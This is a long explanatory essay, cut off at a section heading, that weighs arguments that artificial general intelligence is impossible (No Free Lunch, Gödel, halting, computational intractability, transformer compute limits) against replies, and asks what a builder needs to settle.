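# Is artificial general intelligence feasible, and must a builder settle the question first?

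## What "AGI" and "impossible" mean in this debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to handle the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can. Unlike a program that only plays chess or only translates, an AGI could learn both jobs, and bookkeeping too, much as a capable person does. Some philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists argue that nobody will ever build one. Their arguments variously draw on logic, the nature of complex systems, human creativity or the resources required. Many engineers are trying to build one without first settling whether it is possible.

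The aim is as old as the field of AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated February 2026), an online introduction, the computer scientist Pei Wang recounts that researchers first wanted to build a thinking machine, then drifted towards special-purpose programs in the 1970s and 1980s. A small group revived the old goal in the early 2000s. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited the book that launched AGI as a research field, and about 40 people came to a workshop in 2006. Large companies later adopted the term, and its meaning shifted, as George Musser described in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026).

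These shifts in meaning matter for anyone judging the arguments. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a two-decade-old survey that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. It also describes the dispute in 2023 after a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

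### Four readings of "general"

Wang finds four things that people have meant by the G in AGI:

1. The system can solve all problems. Wang calls this reading naive. Critics attack it, but he knows of no AGI project that has ever proposed it.
2. It can solve all problems that people can solve. This is the usual meaning, and the one closest to the definition above.
3. It can solve all computable problems, meaning every problem that some program could solve given unlimited time and memory. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that weighs every computable explanation of what it has observed and favours the simple ones.
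4. It can try any problem that it can represent, with no promise of success. Wang's own system, NARS, which reasons with too little knowledge and too few resources, belongs here.

An argument can rule out AGI under one of these readings but not another. In planning, for example, a program gets a starting situation, a list of allowed actions and a goal, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, point out that even simple versions of this problem are intractable in the worst case, meaning that a solution exists in theory but the number of steps needed to find it grows too fast with the size of the problem. Suppose a critic concludes that no machine will ever plan well in every possible environment, so AGI is impossible. That is a good argument against AGI under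 the first reading but not the second, because people cannot solve the worst cases either. A removal firm, for instance, loads the van without finding the best possible packing. The argument also doesn't rule out AGI under the fourth reading, which only requires a system to try.

Even within the second reading, the standard varies a lot. Surveys of experts often ask about machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a definition that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces to Müller and Bostrom. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a much higher standard, requiring all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. His proposed test, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years* reported, is to train a model on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at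 general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Almost every human who has ever lived would fail that test. An argument that machines lack Einstein's kind of creativity could therefore be correct without showing that they can't meet the survey definition.

Some researchers would rather drop the yes-or-no question. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out a scheme by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that grades generality in five levels by the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. On a scale like that, anyone who argues that AGI is impossible has to name the level at which progress stops.

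### Three strengths of "impossible"

AIXI is also the clearest example of something impossible in principle, which logic, mathematics or physical law rules out whatever the budget or method. Hutter's design is uncomputable, meaning that no program on any computer can carry out the calculation it requires.

Hutter then defined a cut-down version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a length l and runs each for at most a time t. A computer could run AIXItl in theory, but it would have to go through more than 2^l programs. At a length of just 300 bits, that is about 10^90 programs, far more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. No law rules out AIXItl, but it is infeasible in practice, meaning that it requires more resources, data or knowledge than anyone could have. Something judged infeasible in this sense can become feasible when someone finds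 a less demanding method, and Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, notes that working approximations of AIXI already exist.

The weakest claim is that AGI is impossible by a given method. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who until recently worked at Meta and is one of Goldfeder's co-authors, holds this view of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which produce text one small chunk (a token) at a time. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him on the attempt to reach human-level intelligence this way: "It's just not going to happen". One of his reasons is that if each token has a probability e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1 per cent, that is 37 per cent for 100 tokens and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000.

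The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the answer, so it doesn't apply to a system that notices and corrects its mistakes. Even if LeCun is right, his conclusion is only about language models, and he is working on a different technique himself. A builder (a person or organisation deciding whether to spend effort on engineering AGI) who accepted his conclusion would have a reason to change methods, but not yet to give up.

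### Copying the brain, matching performance, reproducing consciousness

People also disagree about what the machine should reproduce. Wang lists five possible aims: copying the structure of the brain, imitating human behaviour, matching human problem-solving capability, reproducing cognitive functions such as learning and reasoning, and following general principles of rationality. He adds that the best way to pursue one of these aims is usually a poor way to pursue the others.

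For feasibility, the most important distinction is between defining AGI by its structure and defining it in other ways. If someone showed that no computer could ever simulate a human brain in full biological detail, that would end one research programme, but it would not show that a machine built differently must fall short of what people can do. Hassabis, who trained as a neuroscientist, has said that present AI systems probably work very differently from the brain.

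Consciousness, meaning subjective experience, is a separate matter. Goldfeder and colleagues associate the philosopher John Searle with the view that a machine without such experience could pass every performance test and still only simulate intelligence. They set this view aside because it gives engineers no falsifiable test. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence, or to ask whether the machine has a soul.

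A builder needs performance. Alan Turing similarly replaced the question of whether machines think with a test of what they do in 1950. Consciousness would matter to the builder only if someone showed that certain tasks require it. A system without it would then fail at those tasks, and testers could look for the failure directly.

### Does general intelligence exist at all?

In a podcast in late 2025, LeCun said that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is specialised and only seems general to us. If he is right, AGI is impossible by definition, because there is no general intelligence for a machine to have.

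The mathematical support for this position usually comes from the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert began publishing in 1996 and which Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, restates. Take a finite set of inputs X and a finite set of outputs Y, and let every possible function f from X to Y count as one problem. A search algorithm tries m different inputs, one after another, and sees the output each time. A measure Φ then scores what it found. For any two algorithms A and B,

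Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, B),

where E is the expected score and the sum runs over every function. Taken over all problems, then, the best algorithm that anyone has designed does no better than blind sampling. A companion theorem covers learning from examples. If all functions are equally likely, then under common ways of scoring mistakes every learner has the same expected error on inputs that it has not yet seen.

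A small example shows why. Three inputs in a row, each labelled 0 or 1, give eight possible problems. A learner sees the first two labels and must guess the third. Whatever it has seen, exactly two of the eight problems fit, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any rule is right on four of the eight. But if we assume that the two alternating problems, 010 and 101, never occur, the rule "the third label is the same as the second" is right on four of the remaining six, and the opposite rule on two. A mild assumption about which problems occur is enough to make one learner better than another.

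The result therefore depends on the set of problems. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, use a sharpened version of the theorem, in which all algorithms tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the inputs of any problem in the set, in any way, always gives a problem in the set. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, they state a further condition, that every problem in the set be equally likely.

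Such sets are very rare. With inputs of three bits and a yes-or-no output there are 256 functions, and only 511 of the 2^256 − 1 possible sets of them are closed, or about 4 in 10^75. (The fraction printed in the paper is far smaller and does not follow from the paper's own formula.) Rarity alone proves little, since real problems might happen to fall in the rare sets. The better argument is that real problems have structure. On a map of altitudes, for example, neighbouring places have similar values, so a walker looking for the lowest point can sensibly go downhill. If the places were shuffled, the map would be full of cliffs and resemble no real country. Igel and Toussaint prove that a limit on steepness of this kind is enough to break the closure, and therefore the tie.

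Wolpert says he used the uniform average as a tool, not as a description of the world. He also warns that showing real problems are not uniformly distributed does not tell anyone which algorithm to use, because an algorithm succeeds only as far as it suits the problems it meets. Lattimore and Hutter, in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), showed that a free lunch exists if simpler problems are more likely, with simplicity measured by the length of the shortest program that generates the data. Wolpert replies that the free lunch comes from their assumption that simpler problems are more likely. That seems fair, and it leaves the factual question of whether the problems people care about tend to be simple.

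There is some evidence that they do. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found that trained networks could compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tested to well below the size that random labels would need. They then rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, as if they were pictures, and fed them to networks designed for images. The networks still generalised, and a bias towards simple solutions could account for most of their accuracy. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, showed the same bias, as did untrained language models with random settings. These are modest experiments on old systems, and researchers' datasets are not a fair sample of everything people do. Still, the results count against the idea that every domain needs its own specially built learner.

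*The Relativity of AGI* (2026), the most careful recent version of the objection, concludes that "general learning" has no meaning independent of some distribution of tasks. That is correct within the scope of the theorem, and a builder can accept it because the ordinary definition of AGI already specifies the tasks as those that people can do.

Goldfeder and colleagues put the case against the concept most fully. Their first claim is that people are good at what evolution needed from them and hopeless at much else. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it is now not very hard to write a program that beats him. They then ask three things of any definition of AGI: that the goal be feasible, that "general" really mean general, and that someone can measure progress towards it. No popular definition survives. Those that cover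 all computable tasks fail the first test, and those that refer to human abilities fail the second. (The definition from OpenAI's charter appears twice in their table, once under another paper's name, with a different fault each time.)

The theorem supports Goldfeder and colleagues' argument less than they suggest. They take it to mean that no single algorithm works best for every problem, and they add that a finite supply of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. But that treats tasks as if they had nothing in common. A person who learns to read can use the same skill for law and cookery. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, though it can also hurt when they compete. Their other main point is that a system devoted to folding proteins will beat one that must also fold laundry. This may well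 be true, but an AGI in the usual sense has to match people, not specialized protein-folding systems.

Their proposed replacement for AGI, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", would be able to learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't do. This is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. Their paper therefore criticizes a term and proposes research priorities, but gives no reason to think such a machine is infeasible.

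Hassabis had already answered LeCun in a December 2025 post on X, writing that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every computable environment. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. He calls an architecture general if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks that both brains and today's large AI models approximate this. He also used the chess example to support his own view, pointing out that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess.

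Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither kind of intelligence. They say our finite memory, time and attention let us handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and we feel general because we cannot see our blind spots. They have a point about the appeal to theory, because an old home computer with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable, and nobody calls it intelligent. Generality in that sense is too easy to achieve to mean much. Hassabis's examples of chess and aeroplanes are stronger, because they show that people can go far beyond the tasks they evolved to do. Both sides accept that people have this range and that it covers only a tiny fraction of all mathematically possible problems. They disagree about whether to call it "general", which a builder does not need to settle.

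### How far apart opinion stands

In autumn 2026, views on AGI range from "already here" to "never". Agüera y Arcas thinks it came with the first large language models, and OpenAI says it may have arrived, or be about to arrive, with its model Astra. Goertzel has used Astra and thinks it still lacks a creative spark. Hassabis said at Davos in January that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported, and in February he estimated that it was five to ten years away. By October he had shortened his estimate to two or three years, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). LeCun has called predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". The philosophers Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that AGI will never be possible.

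## Proofs from logic and the theory of computation

The usual argument that AGI is possible in principle has three steps:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, can simulate any finite physical system as closely as anyone likes.
3. Therefore a computer with the right program can do whatever a brain does.

The second step is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed that a very simple machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended the idea to nature, proposing that a program can simulate any physical process, including a storm or a brain. This is a conjecture that mathematics alone can't prove, because it depends on the laws of physics. It has good support,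 since programs can work out the consequences of the well-tested laws for any realistic starting point, given enough time. But physicists have no complete theory yet, and one physical process that no program could simulate would refute the principle.

In Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Possible! Really…?*, Eric Holloway, an engineer who doubts that machines can match the mind, gives a version of the argument with less physics. If the world is finite and discrete, a finite string of symbols describes everything a person will ever do, and some program prints that string. Holloway accepts this, but points out that by the same standard a video recording is intelligent. The obvious fix is to replace the string with a table that holds a suitable reply to every possible question. For questions of 100 characters, using 26 letters and a space, the table needs about 10^143 entries. Because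 the table is finite, a program for it exists in the mathematical sense, but nobody could ever store it.

The argument from physics puts no limit on how large or slow the program could be, and it gives no method for finding such a program. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) argue in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* that even if everything is physical, complexity could under certain conditions stop anyone from explaining a system in terms of its parts. Landgrebe and Smith reply in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that mathematics cannot adequately model a system like the brain. The cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that thinking may be computation, but they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes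 no bread". Even if step 2 were false for brains, a builder could still try a machine of a different design.

### The Gödel argument

The best-known argument that minds do something no computer can do starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The philosopher John Lucas made the argument in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in books published in 1989 and 1994.

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so precise that a machine could check every proof. Suppose a formal system F includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel gave every sentence and every proof in F a number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. This let him construct a sentence G that is equivalent, within F, to "F does not prove G".

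*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. If F proved G, it could check that proof and so also prove that G is provable. That is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. If F proved the negation of G, it would prove that a proof of G exists when there is none, which a slightly stronger form of consistency rules out. F therefore proves neither G nor its negation. Since G amounts to the claim that F does not prove it, G is true.

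Lucas and Penrose apply this to a mathematician:

1. Suppose that some machine can establish exactly the arithmetical truths that she can. The machine corresponds to a formal system F.
2. F is consistent, because she reasons soundly.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its own sentence G.
4. She follows Gödel's proof and sees that G is true.
5. She can therefore establish something that the machine cannot, which contradicts step 1. The same goes for any other machine that anyone proposes.

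The trouble is in step 4. Gödel's proof shows her only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she must know that F is consistent. But F is by assumption the whole of her own mathematical reasoning, and Gödel's second theorem says that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. She may feel sure that hers is consistent, but Gottlob Frege felt sure of the axioms on which he had built arithmetic until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction. She also can't find F's axioms by inspecting her own brain, so she wouldn't know which sentence G is.

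The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a neater reply in 1962, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everybody except Lucas can assert it consistently, but nobody concludes from this that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind.

Penrose's later version, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), starts from the supposition "I am F", where F is a formal system. If I am F and I know that my methods are sound, then F is sound, and so is F with the supposition added. This larger system has a Gödel sentence that I can see is true but the system can't prove. Since the system was meant to contain everything I can conclude from the supposition, Penrose infers that I am not F. David Chalmers answered in 1995 that the mistake is assuming that I know my own methods to be sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a machine.

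A builder can drop the assumption that the machine must be consistent and never make a mistake. Human mathematicians guess, get things wrong and correct themselves, and a program can work in the same way. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, the only known shortfall would be with Gödel sentences, which hardly any human job involves. Penrose also does not rule out an artefact that thinks. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) notes that he allows that human thought may be a kind of computation that no Turing machine can perform. If nature contains such a process, a builder might be able to use it too.

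### Claims that minds can solve the halting problem

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of H's output, so that D runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H would therefore be wrong about D in both cases.

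Holloway claims in Mind Matters that the human mind is a "halting oracle", something that can correctly tell whether any given program will stop. If so, no program could reproduce it. He considers the objection that people get the answer wrong for many programs. He replies that if some entries, even infinitely many, are deleted from an infinite table listing every program and whether it stops, what remains is still uncomputable. That is true of some deletions, but a person answers only finitely many questions in a lifetime, and a finite table is always computable.

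His first piece of evidence is that programmers reliably produce software whose halting behaviour they know. A simpler explanation is that they write loops that obviously end, without having to judge whether arbitrary programs halt. They also still release software that hangs. He adds that nobody has completely automated programming. That was a better argument in 2019, when he wrote, than it is now that language models write working programs from a description.

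The evidence would be much stronger if a person could take arbitrary short programs and say correctly whether they stop, in cases that no known method of proof can settle. For example, Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A few lines of code can search for an exception and stop on finding one, but nobody knows whether that program stops. Mathematicians have also spent decades on the "busy beaver" problem, which is to find how long very small Turing machines can run before stopping. They settled the machines with five states only in 2024, with a lot of help from computers, and nobody has yet settled some of the machines with six. We would expect these results from clever people with limited methods, whereas an oracle would have done far better.

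Holloway also suggests testing whether the range of actions open to one mind would require a program too big for the universe to store. If it did, the mind could not be a physical program. But the number of possible actions is a poor guide to a program's size, since a three-line program can print every whole number. He also cites Leonid Levin's law that computation and chance together cannot be expected to increase the information two objects share, which he takes to mean that no program could make the discoveries people have made. But people get information about the world by observing it, and a machine can get such information from sensors or a library.

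### What the uncomputability of AIXI shows

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is uncomputable because of the halting problem. It makes predictions by considering every program that would print what it has observed so far, x, and giving shorter programs more weight:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. A program that is ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. To work out the sum exactly, the agent would have to know which programs will eventually print x and which will run forever without doing so.

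So no computer can be the best possible agent in Hutter's sense, but this doesn't rule out a good one. Finding the shortest program that prints a given file is uncomputable for the same reason, yet people compress files every day, because a compressed file doesn't have to be the shortest possible to be useful. People are not AIXI either, so a machine wouldn't need to be AIXI to match them.

How well a practical program can predict depends on what it has to predict. Hirahara and Nanashima use a notion of compression to characterise, without any unproven assumption, the distributions of sequences for which an efficient prediction method exists. A builder can accept that AIXI is uncomputable and stop requiring optimal behaviour in every computable environment.

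### Recent proofs about certainty and error

Some proofs from 2025 and 2026 apply the same self-referential reasoning to AI systems. The result in *The Relativity of AGI* most relevant to builders is that no computable procedure can certify every system that has AGI and no others. This also applies to a system that tries to certify itself, and so to any plan for self-improvement that depends on such certificates.

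Results like this come from Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program can take the code of an arbitrary program and decide whether what that code computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For AGI, the proof takes any program x and input w and constructs a new program that first runs x on w and then, if that finishes, behaves like an AGI. The new program is an AGI exactly when x stops on w, so a perfect AGI detector would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do.

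Rice's theorem also rules out a universal detector for programs that add two numbers correctly, yet engineers write such programs and prove particular ones correct. If someone defines AGI by a finite list of tasks, with a time limit for each, a tester can run the system on every task and count its successes. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because it concerns what programs do with unlimited time. Certifying a particular system does not require a method that is right about every possible program.

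*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) presents a harder case for builders, a conflict between the three properties in its title. Turing's construction shows how such a conflict can arise. An accurate AI system never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. Someone can write a program D that asks the system whether D stops. If the system answers that D runs forever, D stops. Otherwise, D runs forever. Either answer would be false, so the system has to decline to answer, and D runs forever. A person who trusts the system to be accurate can work this out and correctly answer that D runs forever, which the system can't do.

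This resembles Lucas's argument but avoids its main difficulty by assuming that the person knows the system is accurate. The logic is sound, but the result applies only to a system that never makes a false claim, a standard no human expert meets. It does not constrain a builder who accepts occasional mistakes, as employers do with staff.

Proofs that language models must sometimes hallucinate (state falsehoods) have a similar weakness. The diagonal method lists all possible models and constructs a set of correct answers that differs from the first model's on question 1, from the second's on question 2, and so on. Every model is then wrong somewhere, but the proof doesn't show how often. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) urges care in drawing practical conclusions from such theorems, for the reason given in its title. *On the Fundamental Impossibility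 of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead from trade-offs between desirable properties, and offers its comparison with Gödel only as a historical analogy. People also misremember and make things up, so neither result shows a difference between machines and people.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that thinking is computation and that a program for it exists, but they argue that finding the program by machine learning is intractable.

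They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations s with behaviours b that people might show in them. The data contain no errors. She may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Each situation is a string of n bits, and for each one a set B_s of the possible behaviours B counts as human-like. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

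Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where s is a situation drawn from D. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the score that random guessing would get, so the program only has to beat guessing by ε(n). She doesn't have to succeed every time, either, only with a probability of at least δ(n). Both quantities may be tiny, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. With d = 2 and situations of 1,000 bits, an advantage of one in a million is enough. If there were two possible behaviours and one was right, 50.0001 per cent would pass.

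The proof links this task to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives sample inputs with one-bit labels, and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts the label perfectly or no program of that length predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must say which is true. In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, Hirahara (2022) proved results that imply the puzzle is hard.

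NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. As Quanta Magazine (2023) explains, a completed sudoku is quick to check, and if P = NP, every problem in NP would also be quick to solve, from giant sudokus to breaking modern encryption. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

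Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the inputs of the puzzle as situations and the labels as behaviours.
2. Run the learning method on the samples several times, which gives several candidate programs.
3. Test each candidate on fresh samples and keep the best.
4. If the best one clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

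If a perfect program exists, the learning method must, by definition, find a program that does better than chance. If no program beats chance, the method can't find one that does. The procedure therefore answers correctly with high probability, and it is fast. But on the usual assumptions, Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so the learning method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They extend this to single capacities such as language and perception. They argue that building the capacities separately and joining them up can't work either, because that would be a fast way of building the whole.

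### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the weak point in step 1. In the informal story, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is whatever distribution the puzzle supplies to the learner. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on the puzzle's distribution, and so be no use for solving the puzzle. The proof establishes only that no fast method learns every distribution from which a program can quickly draw samples. Computer scientists have known something like this since the 1980s.

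He illustrates the flaw with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics works just as well if "ImageNet labels" replaces "human behaviour" throughout. Learning to classify those photographs would then be intractable, yet neural networks have done it successfully since 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

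An even simpler argument shows that the theorem can't be about one fixed distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a program A with human-like behaviour exists. A "learning method" that ignores its data and prints A would therefore succeed immediately on human behaviour. A builder, who doesn't know A, couldn't use this method, but it is fast, and the theorem is supposed to rule out every fast method. The difficulty in the proof comes entirely from requiring a method to handle any distribution.

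Van Rooij and colleagues describe their theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Dr Ingenia perfect data and a very low pass mark. Guerzhoy replies that they also made her task harder by requiring success on distributions that have nothing to do with people. Van Rooij and colleagues consider it significant that their proof uses only distributions from which a program can sample quickly, but that restriction still allows labels made by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards to recover it.

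A repaired proof would have to characterise human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn. It might do so by noting that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones that scramble information. Guerzhoy doubts that they can do this in their heads. If they use pen and paper, the written steps could be part of the training data, which might make learning much easier. The proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the built-in preference that makes one learner better suited than another to a particular kind of problem.

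The theorem's low standard creates a difficulty for the original conclusion too. It requires only a tiny advantage over guessing, and present systems appear to have exceeded that for written language, one of the capacities van Rooij and colleagues name. Language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, even after passages thousands of words long. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that rigorous tests keep showing that AI systems are unlike people. In many respects the tests do show this, but a system can differ from people in those respects and still meet the theorem's standard.

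*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which printed the original paper, has since accepted Guerzhoy's reply. In a 2026 article on combining psychology with AI (listed in Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed*), van Rooij and Guest again call AI systems decoys that cannot realistically approximate human cognition. They cite the 2024 paper in support but don't repair its proof.

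Guerzhoy's later paper adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is computationally intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This is some evidence against the view that no physical process could tractably produce such creatures. It is weaker against the Ingenia theorem itself, since evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour, and it ran for billions of years across a whole planet.

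Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. A builder can drop the assumption that a learning method must work whatever the data are like.

### Worst cases and typical cases

The gap in the Ingenia proof is common, and the satisfiability problem (SAT) illustrates it. In a SAT puzzle, the task is to decide whether some choice of values for a set of yes-or-no variables meets every condition on a list. With 300 variables there are about 10^90 combinations. SAT is NP-complete, meaning it is both in NP and NP-hard, so on the usual assumption that P ≠ NP, every method takes impossibly long on some puzzles.

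Now suppose that each condition mentions only two variables. Someone is planning a dinner and knows three things:

- Ann or Bob must come.
- If Ann comes, so must Cat.
- If Cat comes, Bob must stay away.

If the planner invites Ann, Cat must come and Bob must not, which meets every condition. Each choice forces the next, so she follows the chain until it ends or produces a contradiction, in which case she tries the opposite choice. If a chain ends without a contradiction, she never has to revisit it. This method stays fast however long the guest list grows. When a condition has three names ("Ann, Bob or Cat must come"), leaving Ann out still leaves a choice, and the choices multiply.

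SAT solvers, the programs that solve these puzzles, also do well on many less simple ones. Engineers checking chip designs routinely use them on puzzles with hundreds of thousands of variables, which they can solve because the conditions reflect the chip's orderly structure. The same solvers can fail on quite small puzzles designed to be hard. A standard example is whether 21 pigeons can fit into 20 holes with no sharing. A child can answer this, but many solvers can't get through all the combinations.

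The fact that SAT is NP-complete doesn't show that a particular puzzle is hard. Guerzhoy compares this to the Ingenia proof, which shows that some distributions are hard to learn but leaves open whether human behaviour is one of them. Fodor's argument from the "frame problem", roughly the problem of working out what an action leaves unchanged, has the same gap. The general problem is intractable, but Fodor doesn't claim that people always solve it exactly.

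Typical cases are not always easy, however. *The subset parity learning problem* describes a guessing game in which one player secretly picks a random circuit and the other sees examples of its inputs and outputs. On standard assumptions, no fast method gets reliable information about the circuit beyond some statistical regularities. If human behaviour were like the output of a random circuit, learning it from examples would be hopeless. Goldblum and colleagues found in experiments that most real datasets compress well, which suggests that human behaviour is not like this but is far from a proof.

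### Fixed work per step

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue against one method, the transformer, which is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. The amount of computation a transformer does depends on the length of its input, not on how hard the question is. They gave a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, two prompts of 17 tokens, one requesting an explanation of renewable energy and the other containing an equation. The model used exactly 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations on each.

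For an input of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, Sikka and Sikka estimate that a model does about N²·d work. A theorem that Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 implies that some problems can't be solved in that much time but can be solved in more. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model given such a problem "will unavoidably hallucinate". They add that a second model can't reliably check the first one's answer, because checking may also take more work than a model can do.

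The central point is right for a single pass through the network. A fixed amount of computation can't solve every problem. But the details are shaky. For 17 tokens and this model's 3,072 dimensions, N²·d comes to less than a million, over 100,000 times below the measured count. (At that length nearly all the work lies in multiplying by the model's three billion parameters. The N² term takes over only for very long inputs.)

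Their examples have problems too. They say that a model can't work out how many strings of length k can be made from n tokens, because listing them all takes too long. But the answer is n^k, which can be calculated without listing the strings. They also say that multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ steps, which is too many. But writing out the two matrices takes 2n² numbers, so the input length N is at least 2n². N² is then at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³, so the counting argument doesn't rule the task out.

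A computer can verify the shortest route through 20 cities without comparing all of the roughly 10^17 possible routes. A method from 1962 finds the shortest route exactly in about n²·2^n steps for n cities. For 20 cities that is roughly 420 million steps, which an ordinary computer can manage in seconds. The task becomes infeasible with many more cities, for people as well as machines.

A larger objection is that language models can make many passes through the network before answering. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps first, and each new token requires another pass, so the total work grows with the length of the reasoning. A Turing machine also does a small, fixed amount of work per step, and it can compute anything computable if it runs for long enough. Van Rooij and colleagues cite results showing that some highly idealised neural networks have the same power.

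Sikka and Sikka doubt that longer reasoning helps, because each step still has the same limit and the number of tokens allowed is far too small for many tasks. They promise a more rigorous analysis. The first reason is weak if the model can break a hard step into easier ones. The second is a real limit in practice, and they cite work by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

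A person who had to solve it would probably write a program of a few lines that prints every move. A language model with access to a computer can do the same, and the model itself then computes very little. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one, and they mention systems that combine language models with more rigorous software. Their result is about a model working alone for a fixed number of steps, and a builder can give the model more steps or a computer.

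## Arguments that complex systems cannot be modelled or designed

More steps or a separate computer would overcome the limit that Sikka and Sikka describe, but neither would help if nobody can ever know enough about human intelligence to write the program.

### Turing's unguessable program

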